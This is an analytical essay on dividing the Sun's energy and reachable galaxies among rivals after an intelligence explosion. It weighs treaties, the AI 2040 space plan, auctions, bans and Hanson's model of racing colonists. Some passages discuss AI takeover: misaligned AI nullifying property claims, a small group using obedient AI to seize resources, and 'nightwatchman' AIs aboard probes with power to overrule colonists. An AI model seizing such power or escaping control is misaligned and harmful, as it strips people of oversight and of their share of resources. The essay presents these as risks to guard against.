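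The leader would give up very little by respecting other countries' sovereignty. Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an owner of the rest would have hardly any economic reason to take another country's territory. Sharing the gains would be much harder, because 30% of the Sun's output would be enough to make the other side a serious rival again. The leader would therefore prefer to send power, which it could cut off, while the other side would want its own collectors and factories.

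Each country would have to enforce the promise against the other. That could work while both had most of their industry on Earth, within reach of missiles and sabotage. If the leading country broke the promise once most of its industry was in space, the other would have no way to enforce it.

The deal would also leave out almost four-fifths of humanity. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that several countries could jointly develop advanced AI, or that democracies other than the United States could expand their role in making computer chips. Either would give smaller powers something to bargain with, though they would have to act before space industry could make its own chips. Forethought's podcast adds that America's lead in launch could shape a grand bargain with China even without a space race.

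### The space plan in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* proposes a division of space as part of a much larger agreement. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026. The scenario, "Plan A", is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and the world delays it until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and each side can destroy the other's AI hardware if the agreement fails.

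The delay would make it easier to settle who owns what in space. In the AI Futures Project's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with strict limits on AI and robot production. If energy use grew as much, it would reach a little over 2% of the sunlight reaching Earth, so most industry could still be on the ground in 2040. Public research and competition among many companies would also help keep the future leader unknown for longer.

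The plan for space is in a supplement under the heading "Speculative Analysis", and the scenario's epilogue shows how it might turn out. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the main provisions:

- People everywhere receive claims to resources in space, which they can sell for assets on Earth.
- They might have to wait before selling, though the supplement calls even this somewhat paternalistic.
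- The resources might become available in stages, with 10% at once, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium and so on.
- In the epilogue, 10% goes to people who behaved altruistically.

The supplement aims to prevent resources from being divided according to bargaining power. It raises the concern that people who expected such a division would spend the intelligence explosion competing for advantage instead of working together to reduce its dangers.

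*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue* objects that letting people sell their claims freely would bring the same problem back. The epilogue accepts that the wealthy would end up in control by buying other people's claims, so anyone who wanted a large share of space would have reason to get rich first. The essay compares this to Russia in the 1990s, when citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control within a decade. It also argues that people would find ways to game any reward for altruism.

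A reader in the forum thread *AI 2040* doubted that most people would sell their shares. Each person would receive, on average, a ten-billionth of everything within reach, and the reader thought there wasn't enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. Davidson put the physical capital outside his imagined AI company at roughly $400 trillion. Buyers with a tenth of that could offer $40,000 each for a billion claims, 10% of the total, and plenty of people would accept. Economic growth would not protect sellers much if it made buyers richer at the same rate. But claims on the Sun might begin to pay within decades, so their owners would have less reason to sell cheaply than owners of claims on distant galaxies.

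Releasing resources in stages also suits galaxies better than the solar system. Nobody can reach most galaxies for a very long time, whatever the rules. Within the solar system, an industry that captured the first 10% of the Sun's light and doubled every eight months could capture the other 90% in a little over two years. A staged release would require its owners to leave that light unused for centuries, even though they could collect it.

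The supplement suggests enforcing ownership among the stars by putting an AI guard on every departing probe. Within the Solar System, enforcement would depend on the wider agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two powers would tell chip factories to supply only licensed customers and send inspectors to check. A country that cheated could lose its data centres. That threat would weaken if an actor built chips and data centres on many asteroids, so inspectors would have to control what leaves Earth.

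The whole plan also needs a great deal of political goodwill. Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought a government that believed in superintelligence would take over the AI companies. If that happened, far fewer actors would compete, and the plan would lose one of its protections against a single leader.

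### Equal shares that nobody can sell

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue* proposes giving everyone a share and forbidding them to sell it, borrow against it or lease it for a thousand years. US law already has a similar restriction, which stops people from selling their future Social Security benefits. According to the essay, the restriction on shares matters because people could use resources to live longer. Someone with a thousand times as much energy could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long. If so, the benefit of extra resources may diminish much less than the benefit of extra houses or cars.

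If nobody could sell their share, nobody could gain a larger one by becoming rich first, which would remove one motive for racing. Somebody might still try to gain more by making copies of themselves, so the essay suggests counting all clones of a person as one person. A fixed list of shareholders would be simpler, but it would leave nothing for people born later or for any AI systems that turned out to deserve a share.

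Some people would use their shares badly. A reader in the *AI 2040* thread did not want large parts of the universe to go to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replied that the scenario bans slavery and torture, and that mutual tolerance has worked better than fighting over religion. The first reader thought such bans were far from enough. Someone in the thread also raised the possibility that believers would ask AI systems to keep them faithful forever, which would make their societies much harder to change than past ones.

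The greatest practical weakness of these proposals is that most owners would have to hire an operator to run their collectors, since few people could manage a ten-billionth of a Dyson swarm. If one company ran everyone's collectors, it could stop paying the owners and keep the energy. Owners would be safer if they could choose among several operators in different countries, each able to take over from a dishonest one. A dishonest operator could still keep the energy if it was stronger than the governments that were supposed to replace it.

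### Auctions with a common dividend

An international body could instead lease orbits and asteroids to the highest bidders and divide the income equally. Governments have experience with both auctions and dividends. The US government has raised more than $200 billion by auctioning radio frequencies, and Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982.

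Selling the solar system for cash at the start would be a bad bargain. If bidders paid $40 trillion, each of eight billion people would receive a single payment of $5,000. Bidders should therefore offer a share of what they produce. Suppose the leader needs to keep 20% of its output to make a site worthwhile, while its best rival needs to keep 50%. The rival can offer at most 50%, so the leader wins by offering slightly more and keeps almost half. If the leader has no capable rival, it can win by offering almost nothing. Unless the organisers set a minimum share beforehand, the auction would fail in the situation that early rules should prevent.

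A dividend would have the same timing problem as a royalty on sales, so leaseholders might have to hand over half of every new batch of collectors from the start. But a leaseholder whose machines copied themselves every eight months would then need nearly 14 months to double its stock, and a competitor outside the scheme would outgrow it. The auction therefore needs a separate way to stop anyone from building without a lease.

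### A temporary ban on large claims

MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start now on designing a legal framework for claims to resources beyond Earth. To show how hard it would be to negotiate one during an intelligence explosion, they imagine a century in which technology advanced as usual but people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A limit on early claims would give governments more time. Until the parties agreed on a division, nobody would own the disputed resources, but everyone could keep doing research and running small projects.

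The limit would have to be a fixed amount of power, not a percentage of what others have built, because whoever launches the first collector owns all of them. A limit of one terawatt per country, about 5% of human energy use, would allow ten systems the size of SpaceX's million satellites, at the 100 kilowatts per satellite assumed earlier. An actor that ignored the limit and doubled its industry every eight months would match humanity's present power use just under three years after reaching it. If its industry doubled every month, that would take a little over four months, so other governments would have to prepare their response beforehand.

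Governments have agreed to leave resources alone before, but they have been less successful when companies were interested in them. In 1991 the parties to the Antarctic Treaty banned mining in Antarctica, giving up little because nobody was about to make money there. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 62 to 28 for a moratorium on deep seabed mining until an international regime existed, but the United States and other industrial countries voted against it and did not consider it binding.

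American regulators are currently moving in the opposite direction. *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers* (Gough, 2026) reports the European Southern Observatory's dismay at their approval of SpaceX's system, which will affect astronomers' view of the sky. If a government won't delay a project that harms other users now, advocates will struggle to persuade it to delay one over a future imbalance of power.

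Waiting ten years would sacrifice very little, since that is about two-billionths of the Sun's remaining lifetime. But a ban takes away the leader's head start by giving everyone behind it time to catch up, so the leader will want it to end soon and the others will want to extend it.

### Using only an eighth of the solar system

In *How Much of the Solar System Should We Leave as Wilderness?* (2019), the astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed a permanent limit: as long as economic growth remains exponential, humanity as a whole should use no more than an eighth of the solar system's exploitable material. They chose an eighth because after three more doublings humanity would be using all of it. At 3.5% growth a year, roughly the long-run growth of iron production, use doubles about every 20 years. Humanity would reach the limit in about 400 years and would then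 have 60 years to learn to live without further growth.

Faster doubling leaves much less time to stop.

| Doubling time | Time from one-eighth to everything | Share already used when ten years remain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 60 years | 71% |
| 1 year | 3 years | About a thousandth |
| 8 months | 2 years | About one part in 33,000 |

If an industry doubled every year, the limit would have to apply once miners had used two tonnes of the asteroid belt to give 60 years' warning. Elvis and Milligan's reasoning still holds at this growth rate, but the fraction of resources that triggers the limit would have to change with the doubling time.

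The one-eighth rule covers material but not light. A full swarm of the lightest possible collectors would need only about 8% of the asteroid belt's mass, so its builder could take all of the Sun's output and stay within the limit. The rule also doesn't divide the permitted eighth among countries or provide for enforcement. It has clear attractions as a way to preserve wilderness, but in a contest for power it would reward whoever broke it. If one actor took the remaining seven-eighths while everyone else obeyed, that actor would have seven times as much material as all the others combined.

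### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who gets what | Who enforces it | If someone defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China promise | The loser keeps its sovereignty and gets an agreed share | The two countries | The other can retaliate only while it is strong enough |
| *AI 2040* space plan | Everyone gets claims they can sell, perhaps in stages | The US and China at first; AI guards on interstellar probes | The cheat may lose its data centres |
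| Unsaleable equal shares | Everyone gets the same, permanently | Governments and competing operators | Owners change operator, if they still can |
| Auction with dividend | High bidders use the sites; everyone gets a payment | The leasing body and its member governments | The cheat loses its lease, if anyone can evict it |
| Temporary ban | Small projects only; the rest stays unowned | Governments, by inspecting launches and industry in space | Others have months or years to respond |
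| One-eighth rule | Humanity uses an eighth; nobody divides it further | Nobody specified | The cheat can take up to seven-eighths |

The temporary ban relies least on the leader's later goodwill, because others can respond to a breach while the offender is still small. It also postpones the argument over shares. The most workable arrangement is probably a ban with a default division that takes effect if the parties have not agreed on a better one by a set date.

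### Whether claims would survive superintelligence

Every proposal that hands out claims assumes that people will still respect them. *On owning galaxies*, a LessWrong post, argues that this is very unlikely. It says that people who expect shareholders to become landlords of galaxies are imagining the present system with larger fortunes, whereas superintelligence would wipe out existing structures entirely. For the claims to hold, a system able to take the Sun's whole output would have to prefer giving it to humans, who might later replace that system with another.

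A commenter on the post agreed that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, but argued that the survival of property rights was one possibility among many. In the commenter's view, AI systems that obeyed the law and their developers' published rules would keep honouring contracts, and the people in charge might have neither the time nor the wish to replace the economic system. Property rights could still fail even with obedient AI, because a small group that controlled the systems could keep the resources for itself after buying off the people whose help it needed, who would be far fewer than the existing owners.

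These doubts weigh more heavily against some proposals than others. A certificate for a ten-billionth of the Sun would be worthless after an AI takeover or a coup. A limit on the size of anyone's space industry might make both less likely by keeping other actors strong enough to resist. And if AI systems do follow the law, the law on sunlight at the time they began doing most of the work would matter a great deal.

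Early rules can also lock in mistakes. A treaty written today might ignore digital minds, or limit mining but let one owner take all the light. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* says it is fortunate that no past government could fix its laws forever, and argues that people should settle any final code for space only after careful reflection. Forethought recommends that new institutions expire unless their members renew them. But an expiry date returns the decision to whoever leads then, which is what early agreement was supposed to avoid. If all limits lapse when the members can't agree, the leader only has to wait, but if the limits stay in force, the leader has to offer the others something to change them.

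Another objection is that space policy made now will have no lasting effect. Governments advised by superintelligent AI could write better rules than today's diplomats and would feel free to discard the old ones. If rules about space could survive such a change, so could constitutions, dictatorships and other institutions, many of which would seem more urgent. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that aligned superintelligence could solve some of these problems, but better advice would not give a leader a reason to share.

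The 1967 treaty's ban on national appropriation has lasted almost sixty years and still shapes the dispute over mining, but it has lasted partly because nobody could gain much by breaking it. A limit on the first self-copying factories would be harder to maintain, though it would not need to last nearly as long. If it held through the first dozen or so doublings, several actors might have their own industries by the time the leader wanted to abandon it.

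## Whether this contest would come sooner and be fiercer than a race to the stars

The solar system is a very small part of what rivals could eventually compete for. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the Milky Way gives off 100 billion times as much power as the Sun, and that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach of something leaving Earth today at close to the speed of light. Stone nevertheless thinks that the contest for the Sun matters much more than any race to other stars. "Matters more" could mean that the nearby contest would come sooner, that actors would put more of their resources into it, or that it would decide more of the future. The evidence for the first is much better than the evidence for the other two.

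### The Sun stealer and the interstellar conqueror

Stone imagines two actors around 2040, after an intelligence explosion, who both want to control as many stars as possible. The "interstellar conqueror" sends a self-copying spacecraft to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, builds a Dyson swarm there and expands from it. The "Sun stealer" first builds a swarm around the Sun, then uses the swarm's power to launch probes.

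Stone thinks the Sun stealer has the better plan. Without a swarm, the conqueror has to propel its craft with rockets or a laser, and Stone doubts that anyone could make the journey in much less than a century. The Sun stealer could also block the laser, and if the craft needed it to slow down, the craft would fly past its target.

A craft could avoid that danger by carrying its own rocket for braking. If the conqueror sent a one-tonne self-copying machine at a tenth of the speed of light, with the fission rocket that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the craft would weigh about 12.5 tonnes at launch. A 50% efficient launcher would need 1.1 × 10¹⁹ joules to get it up to speed, which is what humanity uses in six and a half days. On their construction schedule, collectors could supply that much after ten or eleven years, about 25 years before the swarm was complete. The first launch to another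 star could therefore come well before anyone had taken most of the Sun's light.

The conqueror would still probably lose. Its craft would need 44 years to cover the 4.4 light-years, and the Sun stealer would finish its swarm 19 years before the craft arrived. A craft launched at that point could overtake the conqueror's if it travelled faster than 23% of the speed of light. Even if none did, the conqueror would have a full swarm at Alpha Centauri about 55 years after the Sun stealer had one at home. No spacecraft has come close to such speeds. Voyager 1 moves at about 17 kilometres per second and would take some 75,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star.

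Stone assigns about 70% to the long-term future being decided on Earth and 30% to its being decided around the Sun, leaving almost nothing for the stars. These percentages are about when a single actor might take control of everything, and Stone expects that if several actors set out for the stars, none of them would ever control the whole galaxy. Even without a winner, that race could still matter a great deal, because a galaxy full of rivals would be very different from one under a single government. Stone is about 90% confident that unchecked competition for the galaxy would be a moral catastrophe.

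### What six hours of sunlight could launch

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how long a complete swarm would need to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. The result, which gave their paper *Eternity in six hours* its title, challenges Stone's ranking. Each probe carries a "replicator", a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet, copies itself and builds whatever else is needed. The probe carries fuel only for slowing down, because a fixed launcher accelerates it.

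"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. It argues for so small a mass by pointing out that a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree out of air, water and soil. Its upper limit is 500 tonnes, taken from a cautious 1980 probe design.

| Braking method | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass with a 30 g replicator | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
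|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The times assume that the launcher puts half of the swarm's usable power into the probes. A probe with no rocket relies on the expansion of the universe to slow it down, which works only for very distant galaxies.

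If the 30-gram figure is right, an actor would need only a small fraction of the Sun's light to launch its probes. A launch that takes six hours with all of the Sun's light would take 25 days with a hundredth of it and 250 days with a thousandth. The 250 days would fall to about six months if the collectors kept doubling every eight months. Either way, the probes could leave about six years before anyone completed a swarm, and perhaps before the rivals had agreed on how to divide the sunlight.

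A large lead in solar energy could almost disappear in a race to other galaxies, which weakens the claim that whoever wins the Sun also wins the stars. Suppose one actor has 99% of the Sun's light and its rival has 1%. If both start launching the same kind of probe on the same day, the rival's last probes leave 25 days after the leader's. They would reach each galaxy less than a month behind, and if machinery there doubled every eight months, the leader's would have grown by only about 7% when they arrived. To keep its 99-to-one advantage, the leader would have to stop the rival from launching, which requires some form of lock-out.

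Armstrong and Sandberg think fear that others will launch first could be reason enough to launch. A dominant group might send "police probes" everywhere to stop dissidents from escaping, even if it had no other use for the galaxies. Two civilisations that would be happy to leave the universe empty might still fill it because neither trusts the other to hold back.

The replicator's mass matters a great deal, though. If it were 500 tonnes, an actor with a hundredth of the Sun's light would need more than a million years for the fusion launch, and how sunlight is divided would matter again. The acorn is also an optimistic comparison, because it grows in soil that other organisms have prepared and does not have to build a rocket.

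Dust is another problem. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the force of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about 31 unshielded probes would have to leave for one to survive the longest journey, and they allow 40. The number needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion. They say reaching beyond our local group of galaxies would then become "problematic". The Milky Way is so dusty that they doubt anyone could launch directly from the Sun. Builders might first need staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the galaxy, or roughly 10,000 light-years away. The six hours would then describe only the project's energy use, and its main launch would happen at least 10,000 years after the first ships left.

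### What a year's delay costs

The expansion of the universe gives us little reason to hurry to other galaxies. It carries some of them permanently out of reach, but Ord calculates that by waiting a year we would lose only about one part in five billion of what we could reach, or roughly three galaxies.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
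| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

He points out that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made the ships faster, or the project more likely to succeed, by just one part in five billion. These figures assume that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. If it does not, the limits he describes may not apply.

Rivals could still be a reason to hurry, but an early start matters much less over long distances. A ship that leaves for Alpha Centauri a year after a rival travelling at a tenth of light speed has to go 2.3% faster to arrive at the same time. On a journey of a billion light-years, it could make up the year by going less than one part in a billion faster. Starting early matters more in the contest at home because growth compounds there, whereas winning a race to distant galaxies depends mostly on having better ships.

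### A way to measure how fierce a contest is

Economists have a simple model of rivals who spend resources to win a prize. Two sides compete for something worth V. One spends x and the other spends y, and each gets a share of the prize equal to its share of the total spending. The first side ends up with a net gain of

V × x / (x + y) − x.

If one side spends x and its rival spends y on a prize worth V, spending one more unit adds V × y / (x + y)² to what the first side wins, so it keeps spending until that amount falls to 1. If the two sides are alike, x equals y and the condition becomes V / (4x) = 1. Each side then spends V/4, and together they spend half the prize's value to split it evenly, which they could have done without spending anything.

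Suppose two sides each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of equal size. Each spends a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of what it owns, and finishes with three-quarters of a galaxy instead of the whole one it would have had if they had split the second galaxy evenly without competing. The waste grows with the number of rivals, and ten equal sides would together spend nine-tenths of the prize's value if they had that much.

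The model predicts an all-out contest for the Sun. If two actors each control half of humanity's present power, V/4 is nearly ten trillion times what either of them has, so both should spend everything they can. But the model predicts the same for the galaxies. By Ord's figures, the reachable universe gives off about 10²⁰ times as much power as the Sun, so two actors who each own half the Sun should also spend everything.

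The two contests would probably differ because effort has different effects in each. In the solar system, a factory that an actor builds to outpace its rival keeps working afterwards, so most of the effort adds to productive capacity. Rivals might put everything they had into expansion and lose fairly little, apart from the resources consumed by weapons, hurried designs and accidents that a slower builder would have avoided. Their shares would not be proportional to their total effort, because a collector that starts work ten doublings early is worth about a thousand of the later ones.

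In a race to other galaxies, actors would put their effort into launching faster and more numerous probes, which can't be used for anything else once launched. Extra speed also has diminishing returns. Over a billion light-years, a probe travelling at 99.9% of light speed arrives nine million years before one travelling at 99%. That lead might decide who gets a galaxy, but the faster probe needs 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram, must be nearly eight times heavier to brake if it uses antimatter, and could be destroyed by much smaller dust grains. On Armstrong and Sandberg's dust model, the number of unshielded probes needed for each of the farthest galaxies would rise from about 31 to more than 10,000. Launching them all would take roughly two years of a full swarm's output instead of 2.3 hours.

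An actor that valued resources linearly might burn everything it could collect from the Sun to gain a slightly larger share of the reachable universe, because a billionth of that universe is worth 100 billion Suns. For anyone living in the solar system, the contest would be as fierce as possible, but the resources wasted would be tiny compared with the prize.

Most actors value benefits less the later they arrive. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away. If an actor values each year's benefits just a thousandth of a percent less than the previous year's, Andromeda, with perhaps 100 billion Suns' worth of power, is worth only a little more than one Sun. At a rate of 1% a year, it is worth almost nothing. Governments and companies that want wealth or security within a century would therefore fight much harder for the Sun than for distant stars. An AI system that cared equally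 about every future year might want the Sun mainly as a place to launch from.

### Burning the cosmic commons

The waste would be far greater if it recurred at every star along the way. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that it might. In his model, colonists travel to an "oasis" around a star, grow a colony there and launch "seeds" towards the next stars. Hanson argued that if no one enforces property rights in empty systems, only those who keep up the highest sustainable average speed will remain at the front of the colonisation wave, whatever their goals.

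Suppose stars are five light-years apart and every ship travels at a tenth of light speed, so each trip takes 50 years. Some colonists stay at each star for 100 years before they send out new ships, and others stay only ten. The first group needs 30,000 years to make 200 trips, and the second needs 12,000. The slower group would therefore find nearly every star ahead of it already taken. Even if almost all the original colonists preferred to settle down, after enough trips the frontier would consist of those who used each star mainly to reach the next.

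Such a wave need not use up everything behind it. Hanson used the model to explain why we see no aliens, predicting "lone oases like ours" among large quiet regions full of unused resources. In a mailing-list exchange that March, the programmer Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed would exist only at the borders between rival regions, so the interiors might stay almost untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last long, and said that a wave might have passed through here without stopping.

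Hanson thought rules would be very difficult to enforce once colonists had left. Anyone who respected property rights would expand more slowly than someone who did not, and colonists who got ahead would already be moving about as fast as possible. He thought the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

Armstrong and Sandberg reply that he assumes colonists make too many stops. If a single system can launch probes directly at every galaxy, two or three generations of probes can reach almost every star, which leaves very little time for selection to work. They conclude that colonists would not tend to waste resources.

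This answers Hanson's argument about evolution, but rivals who can calculate could race without evolutionary pressure. *Space races*, a paper that contrasts the long-range model with Hanson's, acknowledges that the long-range model is not optimised for speed and that competition within a species might lead to other strategies. If the dust problem limited ships to short distances, settlement would also need many more generations, which would give Hanson's mechanism time to work.

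### Whether bargaining would prevent the waste

Participants in a recent online discussion disagreed about how much of this would happen. One thought a very small fraction of the available resources could send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, so burning more would hardly help. Another answered that an actor could use the extra resources for more colony ships and armed escorts instead of speed. If direct launches worked only over moderate distances, and colonists could turn matter into energy quickly, for instance with small black holes, each new colony would also be tempted to burn what it found.

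These positions are easier to reconcile than they look because the possible waste depends on where probes launch. If every probe leaves from the solar system, rivals can waste at most the Sun and its planets, a negligible part of the total. If the race starts again wherever a probe lands, rivals could waste half the total, as in the two-galaxy example.

The two sides also disagreed about bargaining. One argued that rivals would negotiate because they would lose so much by racing, and that this should be easy because few of them would care only about expansion. The other accepted that rivals might reach a deal but thought it would favour whoever could most credibly threaten to waste everything.

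The two-galaxy example shows how large that advantage could be. Suppose A cares only about its share of the new galaxy and is willing to burn its whole half of the old one. B does best by spending about 0.21 of a galaxy. A then gets 71% of the new galaxy, while B gets 29% and keeps 0.29 of the old one, for a total of about 0.59. Against a rival like itself, B would have got 0.75 without a deal. B will therefore accept much worse terms from A than from an actor that dislikes waste, even if nobody burns anything in the end. Bargaining would save the resources but might still give most of them to the most reckless actor. Bargaining could also run into the same commitment problem as within the solar system.

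### Attack and defence between stars

How much rivals would spend to reach a star first depends on whether the first to arrive can hold it. Stone thinks defenders have the advantage once a star has a swarm. A defender could use a fifth of its swarm, and perhaps as little as a twentieth, to hold off an attacker using all of a swarm the same size.

The main reason is distance. An attacker 100 light-years away sees its target as it was a century ago, its weapons need at least another century to arrive, and it learns the result a century after that. Meanwhile, the defender can move its collectors, put dust in the path of incoming weapons and replace its losses. Stone also expects a cloud of debris around the star to absorb the first shots and give warning. A missile travelling at 99% of light speed would arrive a year after the light from its launch, giving a defender who saw that light a year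 to prepare, or 37 days if the missile travelled at 99.9%.

Beams of light would give no such warning, and a swarm is a very large target. If an attacker turned a third of a Sun-like star's output into a laser beam and spread it over the whole width of Mercury's orbit, the collectors there would receive about 12,000 watts per square metre, little more than the sunlight they already get. Narrowing the beam to a hundredth of that width would make it 10,000 times as intense. It would then melt a half-millimetre iron mirror in less than half a second, even if the mirror reflected 90% of the light, and could sweep across the whole disc in about an hour. Focusing the beam that tightly from 100 light-years away would require transmitters about two kilometres wide and extremely accurate aim.

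The far side of the swarm would survive the first hour because the near side would shield it. Its owner would have up to six weeks before the last of those collectors came round into the beam, and could turn them edge-on or hide them behind dust. Still, the calculation suggests that Stone stated the ratio too confidently, at least for thin mirrors. One participant in the online discussion agreed that the most efficient structures might be easy to attack, but still thought it about 80% likely that whoever reached resources first could defend them with little effort. On that view, unrestrained competition would lose about a fifth of the future's value on average, much less than Hanson's argument might suggest.

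Newcomers would be far more exposed to attack. Stone expects fights between spacecraft to favour the attacker for about the first 20 years after a newcomer arrives, until it has built a primitive swarm. The rival whose probes arrived less than a month late would come well within that period. So arriving slightly earlier might not secure lasting ownership, and the two sides would have to fight over or share every galaxy they both reached. A leader in the solar system therefore has another reason to prevent its rival's launches instead of trying to outrun them.

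### An enforcer on every probe

A distant government could not enforce an agreement among the stars in the ordinary way. If someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and Forethought observes that they might prefer to strengthen their own defences instead of punishing the aggressor. The nightwatchman proposal by Delaney and Taylor would put the enforcement on board before departure. It would work roughly as follows:

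1. People in the solar system agree on a short code. It would protect property, forbid astronomical suffering and anything that might destroy the universe, and limit how many resources anyone may burn in racing.
2. Every fast probe that can copy itself carries a superintelligent AI that enforces the code.
3. On arrival, this AI keeps enough power to overrule everyone else in the new colony. It watches large industrial sites and any new AI that might challenge it.
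4. The colony may send out further probes only if each carries a copy of the same AI and obeys the limits on racing.

Colonists would otherwise govern themselves. They could also ask the nightwatchmen to enforce contracts between colonists at different stars, who would find it hard to check compliance from a distance. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, the nightwatchmen would receive it as an update, as long as messages could still reach them.

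The proposal would settle the race to the stars within the solar system. If no probe could leave without accepting the code, no colonist could get ahead by breaking the rules, so Hanson's selection effect would not operate. Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during "a crucial era". With nightwatchmen, that era would end when the first fast probe left. Delaney and Taylor accept that this might mean delaying departure until the code was ready and technology was close to its limits. By Ord's figures, even a million-year delay would lose little.

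Near-perfect reliability would be much harder to achieve. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. If 10²¹ stars each had a nightwatchman, each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing would have to be below one in 10²¹ to keep the expected number of failures below one. Using many different designs to avoid a shared fault makes it more likely that at least one design is flawed. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme if nobody could guarantee that the AI would enforce only the narrow code. It also says it is unclear how much waste the limits on racing would prevent. Once cosmic expansion had permanently separated the galaxies, a disaster in one could not spread to the others, so the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off without creating that risk. However, nothing would then prevent suffering within each galaxy.

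An agreement would also have to cover everyone who could launch, because a nightwatchman sent later might never catch a probe that left without one. This is the strongest reason to think the contest for the Sun could decide the distant future, but it also means the agreement would have to be in place before any actor collects enough sunlight to make a launch hard to detect. Accelerating the one-tonne machine to a tenth of light speed over a month would take about a fifth of the power humanity uses now, which inspectors could hardly miss. An actor that collected a thousandth of the Sun's light could supply the same energy in less than a thousandth of a second.
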